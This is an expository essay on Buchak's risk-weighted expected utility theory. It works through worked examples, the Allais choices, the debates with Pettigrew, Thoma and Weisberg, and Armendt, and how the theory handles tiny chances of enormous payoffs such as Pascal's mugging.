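# Risk-weighted expected utility and decisions with extreme payoffs

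## How risk-weighted expected utility values a gamble

Risk-weighted expected utility theory describes how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Lara Buchak set it out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* as an alternative to expected utility theory, which is still the prevailing account of instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Expected utility theory values an option by how good its possible outcomes are and how probable they are. Buchak adds the agent's attitude to risk. In her view, a rational agent may give worse outcomes more weight, and better outcomes less, than their probabilities alone would give them.

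The encyclopedia lists four challenges to expected utility theory, including risk aversion and outcomes of infinite or unbounded value. Both are relevant to gambles with extreme payoffs, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a fortune or of a catastrophe. In these gambles, it matters a good deal whether an agent is cautious because of how she weighs chances or because of how she values outcomes.

### Expected utility as a sum of steps

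A gamble, in this literature, is any option whose outcome is uncertain, and one describes it by listing the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Taking a job is a gamble in this sense, and so is leaving the umbrella at home. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility (EU) of a gamble is the average of its utilities, with the probabilities as weights:

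EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

One of Buchak's examples is a trip to the beach in uncertain weather. The day may be cold (probability 0.2, utility 2), warm (probability 0.4, utility 3) or hot (probability 0.4, utility 6). The expected utility of going is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. If staying at home has a utility of 3.5 for certain, an agent who maximizes expected utility goes to the beach.

There is a second way to add up the same number, and Buchak's theory starts from it. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, and write Pᵢ for the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

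EU = u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + P₃(u₃ − u₂) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The second formula starts with the worst utility, which the agent is sure to get, and adds each further increase in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. At the beach she is sure of 2. She has a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more (warm or hot) and a 0.4 chance of another 3 (hot). So the trip is worth 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4, as before. On a bar chart with utility as the height of each bar and probability as its width, the first formula adds up the area in vertical strips and the second in horizontal ones.

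### The risk function

Why should a 0.8 chance of one extra unit add exactly 0.8 to the value of the trip? Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that nothing in an agent's beliefs or desires settles this. Two people can agree on every utility and every probability, and one of them may still prefer to make sure of something decent while the other prefers to keep open the chance of something splendid. So she puts a function of each probability where the bare probability stood. This is the risk function, r, and the result is risk-weighted expected utility (REU):

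REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r must start at r(0) = 0, so that an impossible improvement adds nothing, and end at r(1) = 1, so that a certain improvement counts in full. It must also increase in between, so that a likelier improvement counts for more than a less likely one of the same size.

From here on, the running example is r(p) = p², which Buchak uses in her own illustrations. With this function, the beach is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. The guaranteed 2 keeps its full weight, the step with a 0.8 chance loses a fifth of its weight, and the step with a 0.4 chance loses three fifths. Staying at home, worth 3.5, is now the better choice, even though the agent's beliefs about the weather and her liking for hot days have not changed.

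A risk function like this one is convex, so the less likely an improvement is, the larger the proportion by which r reduces its weight. Buchak calls an agent with a convex risk function risk-avoidant. An agent with a concave risk function, such as r(p) = √p, is risk-inclined and gives unlikely improvements extra weight. Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p.

The three kinds of agent place different values on a job offer that *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) works through. A start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed amazingly (0.01, utility 7). A dull, stable job has a utility of 4 for sure. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so the expected utility maximizer narrowly prefers it. The risk-avoidant agent, with r(p) = p², values it at 3.10 and turns it down, while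 the risk-inclined agent, with r(p) = √p, values it at 4.88 and takes it. The step from very good to amazing is a 1% chance of one extra unit of utility, which adds 0.01 to the expected utility, 0.0001 to the risk-avoidant agent's total and 0.1 to the risk-inclined agent's.

In Buchak's account, the risk function r measures how far an agent will accept the risk of something worse in exchange for the chance of something better. The risk-avoidant agent at the beach still assigns hot weather a probability of 0.4, and she has no special desire for safety that belongs in her utilities.

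### Weights that depend on rank

Grouping the formula's terms by outcome gives an equivalent weighted average of utilities. The weight of each outcome is r(chance of an outcome at least this good) minus r(chance of a better one).

| Weather | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this utility | Weight with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Warm | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 |
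| Hot | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The sum is 0.36 × 2 + 0.48 × 3 + 0.16 × 6 = 3.12 again. Warm and hot weather are equally probable, yet warm weather has three times the weight, only because it ranks lower. If the agent's tastes changed so that a hot day became the worst outcome, the weights would change even though the probabilities stayed the same. Economists call such theories rank-dependent because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank.

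Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, presents both forms and prefers the one with rank weights, which he finds easier to calculate with. In this form, the weights add up to r(1) − r(0) = 1, so the REU of a gamble always lies between its worst utility and its best. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does the same to the REU and leaves every comparison between gambles unchanged. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are therefore as arbitrary here as in expected utility theory. Negative utilities need no special treatment, because the sum starts from the worst outcome, however bad that is.

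When r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble can also be described without weights, as the expected utility of the worse of two independent plays. If one play yields at least a given utility with probability P, both plays do so with probability P².

The agent values the beach as an expected utility maximizer would if the weather were drawn twice and she got the less pleasant draw. Both draws are hot with probability 0.16, and at least one is cold with probability 0.36, which are the weights in the table. *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2016) links quadratic weighting to the best and worst of two draws in the same way. The idea extends to more draws. With r(p) = p³, the value of the beach is the expected utility of the worst of three draws, which is about 2.70.

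When r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble is the expected utility of the worse of two independent plays. The worse of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so REU equals expected utility minus half the expected gap between the two plays. In the beach example, the expected utility is 4 and the expected gap is 1.76, so REU is 4 − 0.88 = 3.12. The deduction grows with the spread of the utilities and is zero for a sure thing.

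### Two sources of caution

A person is risk-averse in a good if they prefer a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average amount. Many people are risk-averse in money and would take $50 over a coin flip between nothing and $100. Buchak describes two people who make this choice for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 just as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing.

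Expected utility theory can represent only Alice's reason. It models risk aversion in money as a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Risk-weighted expected utility represents Bob's caution with the risk function instead. An agent can be cautious in both ways at once.

A single choice may not distinguish Alice's preferences from Bob's. To replace the bus ticket example with a smooth utility function, suppose Alice maximizes expected utility and her utility is the square root of the dollars she ends up with. A coin flip for $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25. Suppose Bob's utility is the number of dollars and r(p) = p². The coin flip is worth 0.25 × 100 to him, which is also $25. In fact, Alice and Bob would agree about every gamble between nothing and a single prize, whatever the prize and the odds.

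Alice and Bob's valuations differ when the lowest payoff is raised. If each is offered a coin flip between $100 and $200, which averages $150, Alice values it at about $145.70 and Bob values it at $125. Alice would now give up only about $4.30 of the average to avoid the risk, while Bob would still give up $25. If the flip is between $10,000 and $10,100, Alice would give up about six cents and Bob would give up $25.

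The size of the stakes matters as well as the floor. Eeckhoudt and Laeven derive an approximation for small risks in which the premium (the amount an agent would pay to be rid of the risk) has one part from the curvature of the utility function and another from the curvature of the risk function. For a fair coin flip that wins or loses a small amount ε, an agent like Alice would pay roughly ε²/2 times a measure of how sharply her utility function bends at her level of wealth. Bob would pay ε/2. Halving the stakes therefore cuts Alice's premium to a quarter and Bob's to a half. At small stakes, nearly all of an agent's caution has to come from the risk function.

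A local approximation is unreliable for very large stakes. Alice's valuation of a huge prize depends on the shape of her utility function at very large amounts, where it may be almost flat. Bob's discount is the same proportion at any stakes. With r(p) = p², he gives an even chance of winning a weight of one quarter, whether the prize is $100 or $100 billion.

Some philosophers would object to this whole comparison. On the view that Buchak calls constructivist, a utility function only summarizes a person's preferences, so there is no separate fact about how much Bob enjoys his second $50. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because Alice and Bob reveal different patterns of preference when the minimum payoff changes, and a theory with two functions can represent both patterns without appealing to what goes on in their heads.

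### Why an increasing risk function respects stochastic dominance

When a theory gives up strict averaging, decision theorists usually ask that it respect stochastic dominance, as a minimal safeguard against bad choices. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of utility and more likely to reach some level. An agent who preferred the dominated gamble would be turning down better chances and getting nothing in return.

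The step formula shows that a maximizer of REU never chooses a gamble over one that stochastically dominates it. Suppose the forecast for the beach improves, with the chance of cold falling from 0.2 to 0.1 and the chance of hot rising from 0.4 to 0.5. The steps stay the same size, but the chances of climbing them rise to 0.9 and 0.5. Since r is increasing, each step gets more weight, and the total rises from 3.12 to 2 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.56. The same argument works in general. Across all the utility levels that occur in either gamble, the dominating gamble has at least as high a chance of reaching each level and a higher chance of reaching at least one, so its sum is larger.

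Buchak's own statement of the formula requires only that r never decrease, not that it strictly increase. Better chances therefore never make a gamble worse, but they may not make it better. An agent with r(p) = 0 for every p below 1 considers only the worst outcome, and would be indifferent between a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing and one that pays $1,000 or nothing. Easwaran takes Buchak's risk function to be continuous and strictly increasing, which rules this agent out, though he also shows that infinite weights can give the worst outcome absolute priority without violating dominance.

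### From Quiggin to Buchak

Long before REU, psychologists and economists tried to transform probabilities by multiplying the utility of each outcome by a function of that outcome's own probability. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, uses a series of bar charts to show that this method can give a worse gamble a higher value. If utility equals dollars and each probability is squared separately, an even chance of $100 or $101 is worth 0.25 × 101 + 0.25 × 100 = 50.25. Reducing the better prize to $100 makes the gamble worse, but the two outcomes merge into one with probability 1, and the value rises to 100. REU with the same function correctly falls from 100.25 to 100.

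Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, prove that if the weights always sum to one, and each depends only on its own outcome's probability, then the weights equal the probabilities. No other choice of function would therefore have saved the old method. Diecidue and Wakker then let each weight depend on rank as well, and derive the rank-dependent formula. Merging the best few outcomes of a gamble into one prize doesn't change the probabilities or ranks of the outcomes below, so their weights don't change either. Since all the weights sum to one, the merged prize must have the same weight as the outcomes it replaced had together. That total therefore depends only on their combined probability, which is the chance of doing at least as well as the worst of them.

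The economist John Quiggin had already published this solution in 1982, under the name "anticipated utility". His example was a worker whose wage could fall anywhere between about $20,000 and $21,000, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of each exact figure, and who had the same chance of getting a job that paid $1 million a year. Quiggin thought the million could reasonably have a different weight from a wage in the middle of the range, although the two were equally probable. His first version required a probability of one half to have a weight of one half, which would exclude r(p) = p², but later versions dropped this requirement. Other economists independently arrived at much the same formula, including Menahem Yaari, whose "dual theory" of 1987 keeps utility linear in money and puts all of an agent's caution into the weights, as with Bob.

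Quiggin offered his model as a description of how people choose, but a convex function captures only part of their behavior. Diecidue and Wakker report that many experiments find a function that is concave for small probabilities and convex for moderate and large ones, so that people pay extra attention to the best outcomes as well as the worst. This would help to explain why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance. The function r(p) = p², which is convex everywhere, therefore illustrates one attitude to risk but doesn't describe how the average person chooses.

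Buchak made two additions in 2013. The first was to start from subjective probabilities, the agent's own degrees of belief, and apply r to those. Quiggin had taken the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. In David Schmeidler's rank-dependent theory of 1989, the weights attach directly to events, so a low weight on "hot weather" could reflect doubt about the forecast or caution about relying on it, and the theory cannot distinguish the two. Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than the ones behind expected utility, then exactly one probability function and one risk function fit them, along with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. An observer who knew enough of the agent's preferences could therefore separate her beliefs from her caution. Briggs (2015), in a review that shares the book's title, *Risk and Rationality*,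 points out that the proof needs preferences over an implausibly rich range of options, but so do the expected utility theorems on which it is modelled. *A unified treatment of risk and ambiguity within a rank-dependent framework* (2025) extends the approach to events for which the agent has no clear probability, and separates her attitude to that kind of ignorance from her attitude to risk.

Her second addition is the claim that such preferences are rational. A weight can differ from the probability because of a mistake. Diecidue and Wakker mention the superstition that whatever can go wrong will, which leads people to overrate the chances of bad events. A weight can also differ because the agent has decided that bad outcomes deserve more attention than equally likely good ones. Buchak defends agents who make that decision. They believe what the evidence supports and know what they want,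 and she holds that declining to maximize expected utility does not make them irrational.

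## The Allais choices and the argument for a risk function

The best-known case for a risk function rests on two hypothetical choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The dollar amounts vary from one telling to another. In the version that Buchak uses, a person makes two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
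- C: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- D: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer A to B and C to D. Buchak describes the reasoning of an imaginary chooser called Maurice. He may well win nothing with either C or D, and his chances of winning are nearly the same, so he chooses C for its larger prize. A guarantees him at least $1 million, and for him the chance of $5 million in B does not make up for the possibility of ending up with nothing.

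### Why no utilities fit

No expected utility maximizer can have both of Maurice's preferences, even though his reasoning sounds sensible. Let u($0) = 0 and u($1m) = 1, which only fixes the zero and the unit of the scale, and let x = u($5m). Preferring C to D requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must also be below 1.1, which is impossible.

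It helps to picture a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, much as Briggs does in laying out the gambles event by event.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m |

A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to D and B is identical to C. Under the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, a preference between two gambles should not depend on outcomes they share (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Anyone who follows the principle and prefers A to B must therefore prefer D to C. Maurice violates the principle. Violating it also causes difficulties when someone faces the choice in stages.

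Risk-weighted expected utility can represent his preferences. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and x for $0, $1 million and $5 million, C is worth 0.01x and D is worth 0.0121, so he prefers C if x is above 1.21. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9801 + 0.01(x − 1), so he prefers A if x is below 2.99. Any x between 1.21 and 2.99 therefore gives the common pattern of A over B and C over D. Buchak's illustration uses x = 2, which makes A worth 1, B 0.9901, C 0.02 and D 0.0121.

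The range is this wide because the agent gives a percentage point of probability more weight near certainty. Raising the chance of at least a million from 99% to 100% adds 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 to its weight. Raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Under expected utility, both changes add 0.01. Other risk functions can also produce the Allais pattern if the step from 99% to 100% adds more weight than the step from 10% to 11%.

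### Choosing means to ends

Buchak argues that the choices most people make in the Allais problem need not be irrational, though one could accept all of the above and conclude that they are. Her argument starts from the purpose of decision theory, which she takes to be an account of how to choose suitable means to one's ends. An agent has to judge how much she wants each possible end, which her utilities represent, and how likely each act is to bring about each end, which her probabilities represent.

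Buchak holds that these two judgments do not settle which act to choose. One act may guarantee the agent something she wants a little, while another gives her some chance of something she wants a great deal. The agent must still decide how much to prioritize a good worst case over a good best case. People who agree about every utility and probability may decide this differently, and Buchak describes them as structuring the realization of their aims in different ways. The risk function represents how each person does this, and Buchak counts it as neither a belief nor a desire.

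Under expected utility theory, everyone must answer this third question by taking the average. Buchak asks why averaging should be compulsory, and thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say it is. She doesn't claim that averaging is irrational.

Some philosophers define utility as whatever quantity a rational agent's preferences maximize on average. They can answer that, on this definition, there seems to be no further question about how to combine utilities. The Allais choices matter to the argument because this answer fails for Maurice, since there is no quantity whose average both of his preferences maximize. These philosophers can use their definition to classify him as irrational, but it gives no reason for doing so.

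There is some evidence that people endorse Maurice's reasoning when they think about it. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, cites a 1968 experiment in which Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people the Allais problem and then asked them which of two prepared justifications was more logical. About 40% made the Allais choices, but 80% preferred the justification for them. In a second version of the experiment, 50% preferred it.

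The philosopher James Joyce has suggested that the pattern comes instead from habits that he and Buchak both consider irrational, such as giving losses extra weight and letting the description of a problem determine what counts as a loss. In a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 subjects showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those 14 explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Maurice's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed them. The sample is too small to show which explanation is more common, but it does suggest that some people have the preferences for the reason Buchak defends, which is all her argument requires.

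### What the representation theorem proves

Appealing reasoning may still prove inconsistent when applied to many choices. Buchak's representation theorem addresses this worry. A representation theorem starts with axioms about preferences alone, such as the rule that anyone who prefers f to g and g to h must prefer f to h. It then shows that anyone who obeys all the axioms chooses exactly as if maximizing a certain formula, which in Buchak's theorem is REU.

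Risk-weighted expected utility differs from expected utility mainly in an axiom about tradeoffs. Buchak explains the axiom with coin flips, and her example can be adapted to an agent who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². This agent gives the worse outcome of a coin flip a weight of 0.75 and the better outcome a weight of 0.25. In each row of the table, the left-hand gamble pays $10 more on heads and $30 less on tails than the right-hand one.

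| Left: heads / tails | REU | Right: heads / tails | REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $150 | 45 | $0 / $180 | 45 |
| $110 / $150 | 120 | $100 / $180 | 120 |
| $10 / $50 | 20 | $0 / $80 | 20 |
| $110 / $50 | 65 | $100 / $80 | 85 |

In the top two rows, going from $0 to $10 on heads makes up for the same loss on tails as going from $100 to $110. An expected utility theorist infers that the two improvements are equally valuable and so must offset the same losses everywhere. Since the agent is indifferent in the third row, the axiom of unrestricted tradeoff consistency requires her to be indifferent in the fourth, but she is not.

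Her reason is that heads is the worse side of the coin in the first three rows and the better side in the fourth. An extra $10 on the worse side adds 7.5 to the value of her gamble, but on the better side it adds only 2.5. Buchak therefore keeps the axiom only when comparing gambles that rank the events in the same order, which decision theorists call comonotonic gambles. The sure-thing principle fails in the Allais choices for the same reason. Ticket 100 is B's only losing ticket when tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million, but it is one of ninety losing tickets when they pay nothing.

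Someone could also arrive at the fourth row through pessimism, by believing that a coin tends to land on whichever side pays less. Buchak excludes this with another axiom, strong comparative probability. An agent who prefers that the better of two prizes depend on one event rather than another must keep that preference whatever the prizes are and whatever the rest of the gamble pays. Her beliefs about the coin then stay fixed when the payoffs change, so they can't explain the extra weight she gives to bad outcomes.

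So the theorem proves that a risk-avoidant agent can be consistent by a demanding standard. It can't prove that she is rational, because an expected utility theorist may still insist on the stronger axiom. But it makes the disagreement precise, since the two sides must now argue about whether the value of an improvement can depend on whether it comes in the worst case or the best.

### Pettigrew's fuller outcomes

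Another defense of expected utility is that the Allais table describes the outcomes in too little detail. Going home with nothing after turning down a sure million may be much worse than going home with nothing from a long shot. If these are two different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. However, the disappointment would have to be severe. If u($5m) = 2, A has the higher expected utility only if the utility of getting nothing from B is below −9, which is more than nine times as bad as the million is good.

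Philosophers disagree about whether such redescriptions are legitimate. Baccelli and Mongin, in *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?*, warn against them and conclude that there is "no easy way out" of the paradoxes. Wolfgang Schwarz replies that Baccelli and Mongin start from the wrong default, since there was never a good reason to describe an outcome only by the material goods it contains.

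The most general version comes from Richard Pettigrew, who holds in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He had worked out the method in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He assigns utilities to an outcome together with the act that produced it, so "$1 million from A" and "$1 million from B" are separate items. The utility of such a pair is the utility of getting the same outcome for certain, multiplied by the outcome's REU weight and divided by its probability. The ordinary expected utility of the pairs then equals the REU of the original gamble.

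For gamble B with r(p) = p², the multipliers are 1.99 for $0, 1.09 for $1 million and 0.1 for $5 million. Multiplying the original utilities of 0, 1 and 2 by these gives new utilities of 0, 1.09 and 0.2. Their average, weighted by the plain probabilities, is 0.9901, as before.

Buchak had argued in her book that any such move faces a dilemma. If theorists can give each pair whatever utility they like, they can explain any preferences with any probabilities, and the theory predicts nothing. If they restrict the utilities enough to prevent this, she thought, they will run into contradictions. Pettigrew avoids both problems by fixing every pair's utility with one formula and by treating outcomes of equal utility together.

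Buchak also objected that a pair mixes means with ends, whereas decision theory should give basic value only to ends. Pettigrew answers that people reasonably care how an outcome comes about. Someone may think it worse to kill a prisoner than to let a firing squad kill him, though the prisoner dies either way. Pettigrew thinks the utility of an outcome received for certain is close enough to the value of a pure end.

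Pettigrew is motivated by the view that an act's value is an estimate of how much utility it will produce. He shows that estimates other than expected utilities are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose one bet yields 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and another yields the reverse. An expected utility maximizer values each bet at 50, and an agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet yields 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second.

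In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak grants that Pettigrew's redescription is consistent but objects to the utilities it produces. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so moving it should not change which outcomes an agent prefers, but under Pettigrew's formula it does, as gamble B shows.

| Utilities of $0, $1m and $5m for certain | Utilities of the same prizes from B | Order in B, best to worst |
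|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1.09, 0.2 | $1m, $5m, $0 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.9, 11.99, 1.2 | $0, $1m, $5m |
| −2, −1, 0 | −3.98, −1.09, 0 | $5m, $1m, $0 |

All three rows represent the same preferences among gambles. In the middle row, winning nothing is the best thing that can happen to someone who plays B. Buchak concludes that the new utilities do not measure anything recognizable, because they are a product of two attitudes. On accuracy, she answers that a risk-avoidant agent cares more about errors at the bad end, and that ranking acts is a different task from estimating their results. She concedes that her agents cannot be trying to estimate the value of their acts accurately in Pettigrew's sense.

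Pettigrew establishes that the REU formula can always be rewritten as an average. But the new utilities are defined using the risk function and could not be calculated without it. Since he also accepts the preferences that Buchak wants to permit, they disagree mainly about how to describe Maurice. They would give him the same advice, including about gambles with extreme payoffs.

### Prizes as uncertain futures

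A million dollars is not a final outcome, because the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, and someone who wins nothing may have a wonderful life. Expected utility theorists can replace all the possible lives of a millionaire with their average utility and get the same answer, but an REU maximizer who merges outcomes may value the gamble differently. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) illustrates this with three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 5/9, but it is worth only 4/9 if the agent first merges the two lower outcomes into one at their risk-weighted value of 1/4. Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to fully described outcomes.

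Thoma and Weisberg therefore rework the Allais gambles so that each prize leads to a life of uncertain utility. They replace each sum of money with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution of utility, with a mean of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. They set each standard deviation at 0.2, which they consider generous to Buchak. Luck would have to be five standard deviations above average to add as much utility as the million normally does. With r(p) = p², the values change as follows.

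| Gamble | REU with fixed prizes | REU with uncertain lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

B is now better than A, while C is still better than D. Buchak's agent has the same preferences as an expected utility maximizer with these utilities, and takes the gamble that Maurice turns down.

With r(p) = p², REU equals expected utility minus half the expected gap between two independent plays, which helps explain the reversal. Under A, both plays always win the same million, so any gap comes entirely from the new uncertainty about the rest of life, and that uncertainty counts in full. Under B, the two plays win different prizes about a fifth of the time, and in those cases they are already so far apart that the uncertainty adds almost nothing to the average gap. The uncertainty lowers A's REU by 0.113 and B's by about 0.090,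 a difference of about 0.023, which is larger than A's original lead of 0.0099.

With r(p) = p², A stays ahead of B only if the standard deviation is below about 0.09. Thoma and Weisberg also tried other exponents. At a standard deviation of 0.2, none restored the Allais pattern, because as the exponent rose, D overtook C before A overtook B. At 0.19 the exponent had to lie between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.1 between 2.05 and about 2.9. They find these exponents implausible because they imply more risk aversion than r(p) = p², and even an agent with that function and utility linear in dollars would refuse a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $299. The Allais preferences are common, so an explanation of them should not depend on an unusual and finely tuned attitude to risk.

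One of Buchak's two replies is that the model of life is wrong. She thinks a utility of 2 for $5 million is too high for most people, and tries 1.3. With that change, r(p) = p² restores the pattern at a standard deviation of 0.1, although C then beats D by less than 0.00001. She also argues that the distributions should be skewed. A millionaire's life will probably be very good, with a small chance of going badly, while life without the million will probably be ordinary, with a small chance of going very well. With strongly skewed distributions, she recovers the pattern at a spread of up to 0.17, where each kind of life has about a 0.3% chance of crossing the midpoint between them.

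Her other reply is that people who consider the Allais choices treat the million as a fixed good, as the thought experiment invites them to. If that is the choice they face, their reasoning is sound and REU represents it. If they should instead take into account the uncertainty in their lives, A is not really safe, and Maurice's reasoning does not apply to it.

This second reply is stronger, but it limits what the Allais choices can show. They still illustrate a coherent concern for the worst case, but they give much less support to the idea that a risk function should guide real decisions about money, where nothing is certain. Thoma and Weisberg point out that Buchak expects the two theories to agree closely, under plausible assumptions, once outcomes are fully described. Anyone who uses REU for a real decision therefore has to say what other uncertainty the agent faces, because including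 it can reverse the result.

### One risk function for all stakes

Buchak has another argument against explaining caution by utility alone, based on a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose an expected utility maximizer would refuse a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110, however rich she was. Rabin proved that she must then refuse a coin flip that loses $1,000, no matter how much she could win. Similarly, if she would always refuse a coin flip that loses $1,000 or wins $1,050, she must refuse one that loses $20,000, no matter how much she could win.

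This is because her utility function has to bend sharply enough to account for her refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. If gaining $110 always adds less utility than losing $100 takes away, the utility of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh over each $210 of wealth. Once she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar adds less than a ten-thousandth of the utility it did before, and a billion more dollars add almost nothing.

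A risk function avoids this result. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in dollars also refuses to risk $100 on a coin flip to win $110. But she will risk $1,000 on a coin flip if she can win more than $3,000.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks the theorem is a weaker objection to expected utility than it seems. It assumes that the agent would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, or at least over a wide range. For one person at one time, this is an assumption about what she now thinks she should do if she were much richer. Armendt might turn down the $110 bet today, but he judges that he would take it with another $100,000 in the bank, so his preferences do not satisfy the theorem's condition. This seems right, but it does not address the Allais choices, and Armendt does not claim that curved utility functions can explain all caution.

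Armendt's main doubt concerns the risk function. Buchak's theory lets people choose their attitude to risk but requires them to apply it everywhere. Armendt compares this to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they always do so in the same way. One may ask what justifies this requirement. People often take a sure $490 over an even chance of $1,000, yet prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $490. If utility is linear in dollars, the first choice requires r(0.5) to be below 0.49, but the second requires it to be above 0.51. Armendt leaves open whether it is rational to treat gains and losses so differently.

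Armendt raises the same question about the size of the stakes. He imagines one gamble in which an agent wins or loses 10 units of utility and another in which she wins or loses a billion, where losing a billion is something like slow death by torture. With r(p) = p², she accepts either gamble once her chance of winning exceeds about 71%. He asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second. According to Armendt, Buchak answers that different risk functions for different areas of life would make it hard to compare gambles across them. Armendt doubts that the need for comparison is enough to justify a single function, and expected utility theory, which imposes the same uniformity more strictly, offers no better justification.

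An agent who insists on a 99% chance of winning before she accepts the larger gamble can still have the risk function r(p) = p², but only if the torture is about 49 times as bad for her as the prize is good. The two outcomes are then not equal and opposite in utility, and her extra caution comes from how bad she thinks the torture is.

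## A tiny chance of a vast gain or a vast loss

Buchak gives each agent a single risk function, so the function that makes someone cautious about a job offer also governs how she treats a one-in-a-million chance of something enormous. Such chances pose a well-known difficulty for expected utility theory. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, an expected utility maximizer will give up any sure good for a minute chance of a sufficiently greater one. Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that having it at that probability is better. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states the counterpart for harms, which is that for every bad outcome there is a tiny chance of an extreme disaster that is even worse.

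The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far more valuable reward. The passer-by thinks this is almost certainly a lie. The mugger asks how likely he thinks the promise is to be true, then names a reward so large that even that chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. If the passer-by maximizes expected utility and his utility has no upper limit, he has to hand over the wallet. Lowering his estimate of the mugger's honesty doesn't help, because the mugger can always name a larger reward. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* describes the story as a compelling reductio ad absurdum of fanatical views about self-interested choice.

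### The price of a promise

A gamble with a chance p of gaining U units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of p × U and an REU of r(p) × U. It beats a sure gain of 1 unit when U is above 1/p under expected utility, or above 1/r(p) under REU. With r(p) = p², the REU threshold is the square of the expected utility threshold.

| Chance of the prize | Prize worth a sure 1 under EU | Prize worth a sure 1 with r(p) = p² |
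|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 1 in a trillion | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

The risk-avoidant agent requires a much larger prize than the expected utility maximizer does, but she accepts the gamble if the prize is large enough. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) explains why other risk functions have the same result. If every positive probability has some positive weight, the value of the gamble is a fixed positive number times the utility of the prize, so it grows without limit if that utility does. For example, the function r(p) = e^(1 − 1/p) is extremely flat near zero, so a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking only if the prize has a utility of at least about 1 followed by 434,294 zeros, which is still finite.

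A ceiling on utility would stop this growth. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that one can't explain the ceiling as caution in Buchak's theory, because the risk function already represents the agent's caution. The ceiling more naturally means that outcomes themselves eventually stop getting much better.

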